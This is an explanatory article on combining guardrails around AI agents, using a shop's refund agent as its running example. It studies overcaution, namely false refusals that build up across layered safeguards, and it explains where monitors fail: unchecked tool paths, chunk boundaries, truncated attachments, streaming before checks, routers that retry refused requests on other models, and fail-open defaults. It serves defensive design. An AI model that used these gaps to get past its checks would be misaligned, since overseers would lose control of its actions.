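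Delegating work to another agent would leave a smaller gap. If a front-desk agent hands refund cases to a specialist agent, OpenAI's input guard runs on the front-desk agent but not on the specialist. The guard on the refund tool still runs because it is attached to the tool. For this kind of workflow, OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

### Closing the gaps, and what it costs

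Few companies will manage to check all 15 paths, and they may not need to. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings more than absolute rules. When a design violates one, someone should review it and confirm that the problem is under control or unimportant. A tool that only adds up prices in memory can probably run unchecked, but a background process with a payment key should be checked.

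#### Narrow credentials

The easiest remedy for the shop is to move the payment key from the agent's machine to the server behind the gateway. The retry script would then fail, even though no layer had examined it. Koch argues that runtime filtering alone usually can't make an agent with broad tool access safe, and that runtime checks work best when the design already limits what the agent can do. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that summarises stored documents, with permission to read them but not to change or delete them.

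Limiting an agent's tools helps for the same reason. In 2026, AWS, Google and Vercel patched flaws that let tools run without a model turn. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the flaw in its product could reach only the tools a customer had configured.

Narrow credentials add administrative work because each agent needs its own account and permissions. Tasks fail when those permissions are too narrow. Narrow credentials also can't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it needs. The refund agent has to be able to issue refunds, so those calls still require a check.

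#### Forced routing

The shop could set its network to reject any connection from the agent's machine that doesn't go through the gateway. This stopped both direct network actions in the guardscope runs. The shop would have to keep a list of permitted destinations, and the agent would break whenever it needed one that nobody had added, such as a new courier's tracking page. The agent also couldn't work without the gateway. Requests to a helper program on the same machine would still bypass the gateway.

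Microsoft tells customers to confirm that a tool's address points to the gateway rather than the tool server, and that requests appear in the gateway's logs when the agent calls the tool. These checks establish that the intended route works, but not that it is the only route, so the shop should also try to connect directly to the payment service and make sure the connection fails.

#### Sandboxing

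A sandbox is an isolated environment with limited access to files, programs and the network. The shop could run the shell tool in one that contains the attachment and a file converter, but no payment key and no outside connection. In its guidance for security work, OpenAI recommends independent limits on files, network access and identity alongside tool guards. But a sandboxed agent loses access to things it sometimes needs. Someone has to arrange how attachments get in and results get out, and every exception weakens the isolation.

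Human approval is an alternative for rare commands. OpenAI's kit can pause for approval before running a shell command, even though its tool guards don't cover the shell. This takes staff time, and the approval covers only the command's launch. An employee who approved the retry script at 6 p.m. would not be asked again before each payment.

#### Kernel-level checks

A kernel control can catch actions that start outside the agent's tools, including background processes. An organization has to install it on the machine where the agent runs, which may be impossible if another company hosts the agent. The control may also be incompatible with the machine's kernel. ActPlane, one such control, loaded on one of the kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried but failed on two others. The control's rules also have to exclude unrelated programs.

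Like Tetragon, a kernel control has no access to the content of a request, so it couldn't distinguish a $180 refund from a $1,800 one. Its rules have to work without that information. For example, once the refund tool runs behind the gateway, the shop could use the control to block every program on the agent's machine from contacting the payment service directly.

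## When layers check different versions of the same content

A refund can pass every layer and still differ from the one the layers approved, even if each layer judges its version correctly. The customer's receipt starts as a PDF. The harness turns it into text, the model turns the text into a tool call, and the payment service turns the tool call into a transfer. Each step can drop or change something, and each layer checks only one version. If the text extractor loses the decimal point in $180.00, the filter and the model work from 18000, while an employee who opens the PDF to approve the refund reads 180.

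### Network monitors and the machines they protect

Security researchers described this problem long before AI agents existed. Ptacek and Newsham's *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) examined network intrusion detection systems, which copy network traffic and search it for signs of attack. Such a monitor has to predict what each machine will do with a packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. A machine that has run out of memory discards packets that the monitor counts as delivered, and some operating systems accept damaged packets that the monitor ignores. The monitor then reconstructs a different message from the one the machine received.

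Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular intrusion detection products, and all four were vulnerable. They concluded that network traffic alone doesn't contain enough information to show how the receiving machine will handle it. A longer list of attack patterns would not have supplied that information. Even a monitor with a complete list of the operating systems on the network couldn't detect which machine was short of memory.

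Coding agents have a similar problem with commands. *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* (Paganini, 2026) reports a survey in which ten of eleven agents lacked a reliable check on how the shell would interpret a command's text.

### Redaction before or after fraud screening

Suppose the shop adds two layers to its refund agent. A redaction filter replaces names, addresses and card numbers with labels such as [ADDRESS], so personal data doesn't reach outside suppliers. A fraud screen counts recent damage claims from the same delivery address and sends the fourth and later ones to a person. The customer with the cracked grinder lives at 14 Mill Lane, an address that already has six claims for broken grinders since March.

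The order of the two layers changes the verdict, even when the request, the products and their settings stay the same. If redaction runs first, the fraud screen receives a $180 claim from [ADDRESS], finds no earlier claims for that address and returns "allow". If the fraud screen runs first, it receives 14 Mill Lane, finds the six claims and returns "review". Redaction then removes the address before the text is passed on.

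Redacting first can also cause the opposite error. If the fraud screen stores [ADDRESS] as though it were a real address, every customer's claim counts toward the same total, and the screen would send every claim from the fourth onward to review.

The drawback of screening for fraud first is that the fraud screen's supplier receives real addresses. As a compromise, the shop could replace each address with a code that is always the same for that address. The screen could then count repeat claims without receiving the address. But "14 Mill Lane" and "14 Mill Ln." would get different codes unless the shop standardised the spelling beforehand.

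Any layer that edits text can change later verdicts in this way, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out.

### Questions and answers judged separately

Some dangerous exchanges can be recognised only by a layer that receives both the question and the answer. Suppose a customer asks whether bleach can go into a coffee machine together with the descaler, and the agent answers, "Yes, that works well." Most descalers are acids, and mixing acid with bleach releases chlorine gas. But the input filter receives only the question and the output filter receives only the answer, and neither text is grounds for blocking on its own.

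Anthropic's earlier system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used one classifier for the user's prompt and a second, smaller one for the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers got past it with exchanges in which the harm was hard to recognise from the prompt or the answer alone. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes. It needed no special training, because the researchers gave the existing type of prompt classifier the answer as well.

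Testers then looked for methods that would work across eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious breach whenever one method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. The old system had 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The exchange classifier also refused a smaller share of ordinary traffic, 0.038% instead of 0.073%.

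These results don't prove that joint checking caused the improvement. At the old system's breach rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four breaches on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old answer classifier, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude. Another result also favors the exchange classifier. Testers found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the old system, taking 27 hours each on average, but found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

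The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing than the old pair. Anthropic later reduced this with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier for a joint decision. This final system used 3.5% as much computing as the old pair and refused 0.05% of traffic. Testers achieved one serious breach in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

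A third-party filter's supplier usually can't copy the version that uses less compute, because it can't access a closed model's internals. The filter can still judge both halves together if the harness sends it both.

### Answers that reach the user before the check ends

Streaming means sending an answer to the user piece by piece while the model is still producing it. According to NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, its main purpose is to shorten the wait for the first words. With streaming, output checks have to work on an unfinished answer, and the company running the agent has to decide whether each piece goes first to the check or to the user.

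Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to a model, can both check streamed text either before or after sending it to the user. By default, Bedrock checks the text first (AWS, *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*), while NeMo sends it first (NVIDIA, *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*). NeMo's default applies only if the developer has turned on streaming for answers that have output checks.

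| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Default for streamed answers | Check each piece, then show it | Show each piece, then check it |
| Alternative | Show each piece at once and check in the background | Check each piece, then show it |
| If a check fails after the text has gone out | Blocks the pieces that follow | Ends the answer with an error |

In both products, showing text before the guardrail checks it means that a user may already have read content the guardrail later flags. On Bedrock, AWS also doesn't support masking sensitive information in that mode, so a shop that switched to it for speed could no longer rely on Bedrock to redact its answers.

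Other suppliers also let customers trade safety for speed. By default, OpenAI's guardrails finish all their checks before any text appears. Developers can turn on streaming, but OpenAI warns that forbidden text may then appear briefly. The gateway company Portkey describes an option that streams the whole answer and sends the verdict afterwards. The customer's software then has to decide whether to retry, filter the answer or show a warning.

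A late verdict may do little harm in a chat window, although the shop might struggle to take back "We have approved your refund of $1,800". It matters more for tool calls, because a harness that runs each call as soon as it arrives in the stream could pay the refund before the verdict comes. The harness should therefore hold tool calls until the check finishes, even if it lets ordinary text through early.

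### Text that exceeds a guardrail's limit

Checking an answer in pieces also limits what a guardrail can compare. By default, NeMo checks 200 new tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, along with the last 50 from the previous piece. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200, and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. If a customer's name is at token 150 and the card number starts at token 201, no check includes both.

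The overlap helps when a sentence runs across two pieces, and developers can enlarge both settings. But when checks run before text goes out, larger pieces delay the first words. Bedrock's agent service works in much smaller steps, with a default interval of 50 characters (AWS, *StreamingConfigurations*, 2026), the length of "Your refund of $180 will reach your card by Friday".

Guard models also have a maximum input length. If the harness cuts a 40-page attachment to fit, the guard checks only the opening pages, but the agent acts on all forty. The decision record may contain only the word "allow" and not show that most of the document went unchecked. Splitting the attachment into several checks covers every page, but again separates passages that might be suspicious only when read together. The shop could instead send oversized documents to a person, but customers who attach long, innocent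 files would have to wait longer.

Guardrail tests can have the same blind spot. Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens when they compared their probe with other classifiers, so their comparison doesn't cover longer exchanges.

### Actions that change after approval

A check can also go out of date. Ptacek and Newsham noted that a network monitor and the machine it protects receive the same packet at slightly different times, and something may happen to the machine in between. When an agent waits for human approval, hours can pass between the check and the action.

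Suppose an employee approves "refund this order in full" while the order contains only the $180 grinder. The approval covers a description, and the refund tool looks up the price when it runs. If the customer has since added a $60 set of spare parts to the order, the tool pays out $240. The employee made no mistake, and the tool followed the approved wording.

A tool's definition can also change. An MCP tool server supplies the harness with each tool's name, description and parameters, and the server's owner can update them later. For example, the refund tool might take only an amount when the shop approves it, and a later version might add an optional currency. The shop's gateway rule, written when every amount was in dollars, would still compare the amount with 500. The gateway would therefore allow a refund of 450 Kuwaiti dinars, which is well over $1,000.

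### When secure parts make an insecure whole

Computer scientists have studied the more general question of whether a system is secure if all of its components are. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) studied this question for noninterference, which roughly requires that outsiders can't infer anything about secret inputs from what they observe.

The answer depends partly on how the components connect. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when there is no feedback from the second component to the first. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found much the same for a family of related conditions. If two components meet one of these conditions and form a one-way chain, the chain generally meets it too, but some of the conditions can fail when there is feedback.

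Suppose, for example, that two machines send and receive secret messages, and each publicly announces whether its total number of messages so far is odd or even. Each machine also sends secret messages at random, which could make its total odd or even whether or not it has received any. An outsider who hears "odd" therefore learns nothing about whether anyone has sent that machine a message.

Now suppose the machines are connected so that each sends its messages only to the other, and outside messages come in only through the first. Every message between them adds one to both totals, while a message from outside adds one only to the first machine's total. If the first machine announces "odd" and the second announces "even" at the same moment, the outsider knows that at least one secret message came in. A one-way connection wouldn't leak this, because the second machine would still send random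 messages elsewhere, so its total would remain unpredictable.

McLean also shows that removing some of a system's possible behaviours can create a leak. If a system can produce any public output whatever its secret input is, the output reveals nothing about that input. A restricted version that always repeats the secret input as its next public output reveals that input, even though the original system could also have behaved that way. A filter that blocks outputs also removes possible behaviours. If the shop's filter withholds the reply "your account is in good order" only from customers on a private fraud list, a customer who gets no reply can work out that they are on the list.

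More recently, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each meet a security condition that working software enforces and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

Some stricter conditions still hold under feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described one called restrictiveness. McLean proposed a simpler one called separability, under which any secret activity must be compatible with any public activity. Separability is so strict that a system can't record public events in an audit file that it sends out on a secret channel, which a company might well want its monitor to do.

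All these theorems concern secrecy, so they don't predict whether a stack will catch a harmful request. They are relevant to layers that protect confidential data, because agents have many feedback paths. Tool results go back to the model, and so do the messages a framework guard sends when it rejects a call. Even if each supplier has shown that its own product leaks nothing, a shop therefore can't conclude that its customers' data is safe.

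### Keeping the versions the same

The shop can convert each item into one standard form, called a canonical form, before any layer checks it. For example, each address gets one spelling and every amount includes a currency. Every later step has to use that form, so once the filter has approved the text of a receipt, the agent shouldn't go back to the original PDF.

Paganini describes how Continue, the one agent that did well in the survey, splits a shell command into its parts before judging it. Adversa AI, the company behind the survey, estimates that an experienced engineer could build the same design in two days, although it leaves some gaps. The conversion also has to match what the receiving program will do with the input, or it only adds another version of the content.

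Approval should apply to the exact action. The employee would approve a refund of 180 US dollars for a particular order to a particular card, rather than "refund this order in full". The harness can then compute a hash, a short code that changes if any of these details or the tool's definition changes. Just before the tool runs, the harness computes the hash again and asks for a new approval if the two differ. But employees will have to approve some actions twice because of harmless changes, such as a corrected typo in a tool's description, and they may start approving without looking.

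The last check should sit as close as possible to the point where the action takes effect. Ptacek and Newsham observed that monitors on the machine have an advantage over network monitors because they can get accurate information from the operating system about what is happening. The shop's equivalent is a check on the server that issues refunds. That server has the final amount, the current price and any earlier refunds on the order, and it would also check payment requests that hadn't passed through any other layer. It doesn't have the customer's email, so the shop still needs an earlier content check.

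## Conflicting verdicts and the build-up of false refusals

A check on the payment server and an earlier content check can return opposite verdicts on the same refund even when both work correctly. The shop has to decide in advance which verdict counts. The usual choice is to let any layer stop a request, which keeps misses low, but the layers' false refusals add up.

### Why correct layers disagree

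When a customer politely asks for a $180 refund on a neighbour's order, the content filter allows the email and the payment server refuses the refund. Both decisions are correct, because only the server checks who is entitled to the money.

A content filter can also block a request that an authorisation check allows. For example, a customer reports that a fraudster posing as the shop's courier has threatened to smash her windows unless she pays a fee, and she pastes in all eleven messages. The authorisation check allows the request because she has every right to report this, but a filter for violent threats blocks it because the messages contain such threats. Some providers' checks are similarly broad. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so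 text the user never typed can trigger them.

Layers can also reach conflicting verdicts because one has context that another lacks. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project file that an agent may email to an authorised manager but not to an outsider. A layer that receives only the file can't tell the two cases apart.

Layers that check for the same thing may have different thresholds. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, a violence filter set to Low flags content of low severity and above, while one set to High flags only the most severe content. Two filters with these settings would disagree about a mild threat even if they ran the same classifier.

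The guardrails also return different sets of verdicts. The shop's gateway returns ALLOW or DENY, its third-party filter returns true or false, and the layers in Yang's study could return allow, warn, block or review. The harness has to translate these before it can combine them. A true-or-false field has no value for a doubtful case, so the harness may treat a borderline flag as a firm block.

### Rules for combining verdicts

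Access control had this problem long before AI agents did. XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard language for access rules. A request can have four outcomes: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers it) and Indeterminate (the evaluation failed). A combining algorithm turns the outcomes of several rules into one. ITU (2013), the UN's telecommunication agency, lists eight current algorithms and four legacy ones. The main ones work like this:

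- Deny-overrides: one Deny beats any number of Permits.
- Permit-overrides: one Permit beats any number of Denies.
- First-applicable: the first rule that matches the request decides. Firewalls typically work this way.
- Deny-unless-permit: the result is Permit if any rule permits, and Deny in every other case.
- Only-one-applicable: exactly one policy should cover each request, and an overlap counts as an error. OASIS, the body behind XACML, has removed this algorithm from its draft of version 4.0.

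Under deny-unless-permit, despite the strict-sounding name, a content filter's Permit would override the payment server's Deny. The algorithm also hides the difference between a layer that has no rule for a case and one that has failed, as Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm* points out. Permit-overrides keeps that difference. According to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, if no rule permits a request, one denies it and one fails, the outcome is Indeterminate, not Deny. This makes sense because the failed rule might have permitted the request, but the surrounding software then has to decide what to do.

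XACML has no algorithm for taking a majority vote or letting a model choose, but companies use both methods with AI guardrails. Many also make one layer the authority for a given kind of decision. The table shows how each approach handles verdicts other than a plain "allow" or "block".

| Rule | Redact | Review | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most restrictive wins | Beats "allow", loses to "block" | Beats "allow", loses to "block" | Needs its own place in the order |
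| First match | Ends the checks, unless the edited text goes on to the next layer | Ends the checks, even if a later layer would have blocked | The next layer decides |
| Majority | Fits neither side of a yes-or-no vote | Fits neither side of a yes-or-no vote | Shrinks the vote and can cause a tie |
| Designated authority | Counts only if the authority returns it | Counts only if the authority returns it | Leaves no verdict, unless the company has named a deputy |
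| A model chooses | Depends on the model's choice | Depends on the model's choice | Depends on the model's choice |

Redaction is hard to rank against other verdicts because it also changes the text. If one layer removes a card number and another sends the case to an employee, the shop probably wants both.

#### Most restrictive wins

When verdicts conflict, *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues at Oracle, 2026) applies the most restrictive one. From most to least restrictive, the verdicts are block, confirmation, reflection and allow. Confirmation pauses the action until the user approves it. Reflection doesn't stop the action, but gives the agent feedback so that it can correct its course. The researchers chose a fixed order so that the same verdicts always produce the same result, without relying on another model's judgment.

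In one test, a request expanded a quiz task for one student into access to every student's records. The guard inside the agent allowed it, but a check against the agent's permitted role blocked it, and the block took precedence under the fixed order.

An agent can remain useful under this rule. Across three agent models, MAS-Guard cut the share of successful attacks from 27–31% to 4–9%. Success on harmless tasks stayed above the researchers' minimum, which was the lower end of the 95% interval for the unprotected agent. Four of the eight other defences tested often fell below it. But the experiments varied which guardrails were on, not how their verdicts were combined, so they aren't evidence that this order is better than another. One team also designed all of MAS-Guard's layers to use the same four verdicts, and layers from five suppliers won't share a set of verdicts.

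#### A model that chooses

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how CUGA, an IBM agent with a built-in policy system, handles conflicts between its policies. CUGA ranks policies that block a request above those that only advise the agent. It checks keywords first. If a request resembles several policies written in ordinary language, a language model picks the most suitable one and gives a confidence score and a reason. When several approval policies match a tool, the one with the highest priority applies.

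A model can use context that a fixed order doesn't. For example, it can recognize that the customer is quoting the threats, not making them. But it may also decide two similar cases differently, and it can share the weaknesses of the judges it chooses between. Shlomov and colleagues report that CUGA's policy system raised task success on two business benchmarks, but they give no separate error rate for choosing between conflicting verdicts.

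#### Conflicts found in advance

Some conflicts can be found before any request arrives. Nguyen and colleagues define two rules as conflicting if the rules return opposite decisions and at least one possible event satisfies both. They write each rule as conditions on fixed fields, such as the recipient and the data's sensitivity, so a program can search for overlaps and reject any new rule that contradicts an existing one.

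That works within a single policy, but a purchased classifier has no list of conditions to search, and two suppliers rarely describe events with the same fields. In VEPA, a language model also fills in some of the fields, so rules that don't conflict can still produce a wrong decision if the model misreads the event.

### Which settings apply when a model and an agent each have a guardrail

An agent's guardrail on Foundry replaces the model's, even when the model's is stricter. In Microsoft's example, the model's violence filter is set to High and the agent's to Low, which is the stricter setting. The agent's setting applies to the user's input and the final output, so swapping the two would leave the agent with the looser filter.

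An agent inherits its model's guardrail unless it has its own, so giving it one can remove protections or cause new refusals. Suppose an employee gives the shop's refund agent a new guardrail just to add a check for personal data. Any control in the model's guardrail that the employee doesn't copy across stops protecting the agent. Some can't be copied, because Microsoft doesn't yet support certain preview controls for agents. A model's guardrail can also label content without blocking it, but an agent's guardrail always blocks what it flags. If the shop had set a control only to label content while it checked how the control performed, the same control on the agent would start refusing customers.

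Companies can set minimum guardrail requirements for a whole organisation. Microsoft describes these as the settings a model deployment needs to comply. An agent with its own guardrail may not have the same protection, even if the model deployment complies.

### What happens after a provider refuses

A refusal by the model provider may not be final either. Many companies use a router, a gateway that sends a request to another model when the first one fails. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes a service that, by default, tries the next model on the customer's list after any error, including downtime, a rate limit or a refusal due to content moderation.

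A single classifier can block a request within one provider's service, but such a router lets a request through if any one of three providers accepts it. This is XACML's permit-overrides rule. If each provider's checks missed 10% of dangerous requests and their errors were unrelated, the router would let through 27% of those requests. It would also let through nearly every legitimate request that only one provider refused. A company that turned on the router to keep working during outages may not have intended either effect.

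Other products separate outages from refusals. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes a gateway with a separate fallback list for content-policy violations, so a company can route refused requests differently from traffic during an outage. On Anthropic's API, retries after a refusal are off by default. Once the customer enables them, only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers a retry, while rate limit and server errors go back to the customer, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

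Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a less capable model may properly answer a request that a stronger one declined. It recommends a fallback model for some categories of refusal but not others, and the fallback model can also refuse. The response includes the name of the model that answered. Fallback models are used partly because classifiers make mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security, biology and machine-learning work can trigger the classifiers.

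A retry can affect more than one of an agent's answers, because after a fallback Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. One wrongly flagged attachment could therefore leave the shop's refund agent running on a model the shop has never tested with its refund tool.

Routers also have to recognise a refusal. Anthropic lists three forms: a normal response marked as a refusal, an error code, and ordinary text in which the model declines. A router that reacts only to errors would retry after the error code but pass the other two along as ordinary answers. LiteLLM lets customers write a rule that treats certain words in an answer as a failure and sends the request to another model. If the shop's agent correctly replied that it couldn't approve a refund, a loosely written rule might cause the router to keep retrying until some model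 approved it.

The shop can limit the damage by running its own checks on every response from the router, whichever model wrote it. A refusal from the payment server should never trigger a retry on another model, because switching models doesn't change who owns the order.

### Whether "review" counts as a catch

Sending a case to a person neither allows nor blocks it, so anyone measuring a guardrail has to decide how to score it. Yang scored every result both ways, as a catch because the action had not run and as a miss because no layer had stopped it.

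Whether "review" counted as a catch or a miss mattered most for GPT-5.5, which returned it on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The other three judges returned it 2, 12 and 17 times, and the rule layer 3 times. GPT-5.5 was easily the most accurate judge when review counted as a catch, missing only 1.4% of dangerous actions. Its miss rate rose to an unremarkable 9.8% when review counted as a miss.

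Yang counts five conclusions that reversed between the two versions:

| Conclusion | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation (φ) with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra dangerous actions caught when GPT-5.5 joined three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
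| Multiplication-equivalent layers in pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

The last three changed in size more than direction, so "reversed" is a strong word for them. But all five changes favored the judge that deferred most often. A buyer who counted "review" as a catch when comparing these judges would have paid for a layer whose apparent advantage came largely from passing work to someone else.

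The right version depends on who receives the cases. Yang's study couldn't determine this because it had no human reviewers. If the shop has staff who examine each refund before it goes out, "review" is close to a catch. If nobody works at night and the harness releases pending refunds after an hour, "review" is a delayed "allow". If the harness cancels them instead, each legitimate pending refund becomes a false refusal.

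### The price of letting any layer veto

When any layer can stop a request, a legitimate one has to pass them all. If the layers' false refusals are unrelated, and f₁ to fₙ are their individual rates, then:

share of legitimate requests stopped = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

If five layers each wrongly refuse 2% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, together they refuse 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of legitimate requests. The total would be 2% if all five refused the same requests and 10% if no two layers refused the same one.

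Overlap between layers wastes money when they miss the same cases, but it helps when they wrongly refuse the same cases, because fewer customers are affected. A company that picks varied layers to reduce its misses may therefore also get a wider variety of false refusals.

False refusals also accumulate over the actions in a long task. If 1% of actions are wrongly refused, 33% of 40-action tasks (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) will be interrupted at least once. If all five layers check every action and each wrongly refuses 2%, the share rises to 98%. To keep the share to 5%, each layer could wrongly refuse only about one action in 3,900. Even five independent layers that matched the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final classifier system would interrupt 9.5% of these tasks. The agent may find another way to finish an interrupted task, but if it doesn't, someone waiting for a refund, for example, may not get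 one.

When threats are rare, false refusals can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 50 of the shop's 10,000 refund requests are fraudulent. Five layers that each wrongly refuse 2% of honest requests, and whose errors are unrelated, would together stop about 955 honest requests and at most 50 fraudulent ones, so at least 95% of the refused requests would be honest.

These calculations assume that each layer has a stable rate of false alarms, which may not be true. Yang also tested the judges on 379 harmless actions. A judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two collections raised false alarms on 6 of the actions in one and 76 in the other. The wording of the instructions and the way the tasks reached the model had changed between the two. A judge that raises few false alarms in a trial could therefore stop a fifth of legitimate actions once the shop uses it with a different prompt.

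### A stack that refused 83% of harmless prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed directly measured how false refusals built up across the seven safeguards they had placed around Vicuna. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to their harmful ones, and 400 more from OR-Bench, a public benchmark for false refusals. They counted a refusal whenever a prompt got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or Vicuna declined.

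| Safeguard | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna alone) | 8% | 16% |
| Improbable-text filter | 8% | 16% |
| Unusual-text check | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Added instruction to refuse | 39% | 86% |
| Refused by at least one safeguard, each tested alone | 60% | 90% |
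| All seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

The worst single safeguard refused 39% of the matched prompts. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60% between them, so a company that merged those results would have expected the stack to refuse 60%. The assembled stack refused every prompt that any safeguard had refused alone, plus another 23.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to safeguards that change what the model does. The added instruction and the aggregator together can make Vicuna decline a prompt that it would answer with either one alone. The probes then read internal activity that the other safeguards have already changed.

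The assembled stack's false refusal rate was slightly higher than the 81% that the formula predicts for unrelated refusals. That prediction is probably too high, because each safeguard's rate includes prompts that Vicuna refuses by itself. If those are the same eight prompts in every row, and only the additional refusals are unrelated, the prediction falls to about 68%, and the stack exceeds it by much more.

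These refusals gave little protection. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards refused 82% of the matched harmless prompts, yet 57% of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. The middle-layer probe's threshold was meant to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts.

Both sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones, so a shop's everyday emails would trigger far fewer refusals. The matched set is also small, so the 95% interval for the full stack is wide, from 74% to 89%. The experiment could not detect a build-up on Llama 2, which refused half of the matched prompts without any safeguards and all of them with the full stack.

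### What voting gives up

An obvious way to reduce false refusals is to refuse a request only when more than one layer objects. Suppose three layers with unrelated errors each miss 10% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuse 2% of legitimate ones.

| Objections needed to block | Dangerous requests missed | Legitimate requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Two | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Three | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

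Blocking a request only when two guardrails object, rather than one, cuts false refusals by a factor of 50 but lets through 28 times as many dangerous requests. This may be acceptable for a filter on rude language but is less suitable for one on payments. Correlated errors between guardrails make both rates harder to predict.

Majority voting makes sense only among layers that check for the same thing. If four content filters allow a polite request for a neighbour's refund and the payment server refuses it, a majority vote would send the money to the wrong person, because the filters don't check who owns the order.

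Running filters in sequence can have the same effect as a vote. In an example from LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder*, a request that fails a quick filter goes to a stricter one, while a request that passes the quick filter goes straight through. If passing the second filter also lets a request through, the pipeline blocks only what both filters reject. The strict filter can then let through legitimate requests that the quick one wrongly rejected, but it can't catch anything the quick one missed.

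### What escalation gives up

Another option is to block only clear cases automatically and check doubtful ones again. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested this with Jev, a model that returns a probability of harm. In the test, Jev guarded a small chat model on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming.

| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
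|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Block any prompt that scores at least 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Block at 0.9, and check the answer for scores from 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The second look cut false refusals by more than half but more than doubled the share of harmful prompts answered. Most of the change came from the looser limit on prompts. With the same limits and no check on answers, the system would have answered 6.5% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.6% of the harmless ones. The check stopped 13 answers, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones.

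The reviewer allowed some harmless questions that the simple filter had blocked, such as "What is suicide?", but it also blocked an answer about staging a massacre for a TV show, which the filter had allowed. The reviewer received only the answer and not the question, which may have made fiction harder to recognise. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that choosing a better threshold for the single filter gave most of the benefit, and the remaining advantage did not appear consistently on separate data.

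A human reviewer can look up the order, read the whole email and phone the customer, and so should make fewer such mistakes. But if the shop sent every flagged request to staff instead of blocking it, reviewing the 955 honest requests in the earlier example would take about 48 hours at three minutes each, and the customers would have to wait.

The choice of reviewer also matters. MAS-Guard's "confirmation" sends an action to the user for approval. If the user is the customer who wants the refund, their approval adds no protection against fraud, so the shop would have to route those requests to an employee.

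The shop could give its layers different powers. The payment server's refusals would be final, because they rest on facts about the order. If one content filter flagged a refund request, the request would go to an employee for review, and it would be blocked outright only if two filters flagged it. The customer with the eleven threatening messages would probably still reach a person, unless both filters flagged the same threats.

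## Guardrails that time out, break or are blocked by another filter

Rules for combining verdicts depend on every layer returning one. Sometimes a layer doesn't, because its server is down, the check takes too long or another company's filter blocks the check itself. A layer that fails open then lets the request through unchecked, and a layer that fails closed stops it. Each supplier chooses its own default, so one stack can contain both kinds of layer.

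### What products do by default

The table shows the defaults of four suppliers. The first row comes from Microsoft's documentation. The two rows on Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and answers, come from Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* and *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. Fiddler sells a filter for passwords and personal data, which here runs behind the LiteLLM gateway. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes a library that adds checks to model calls.

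| Failure | Default | What the caller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow | Open | A normal answer with status code 200, plus an error object in the filter results |
| Model Armor is unreachable from Google's Agent Platform | Open | A normal answer |
| Model Armor is unavailable to Gemini Enterprise, configured through the API | Closed | No answer |
| LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler's server | Closed | An error |
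| A check inside Fiddler takes more than 12 seconds | Open | A normal result with status code 200 |
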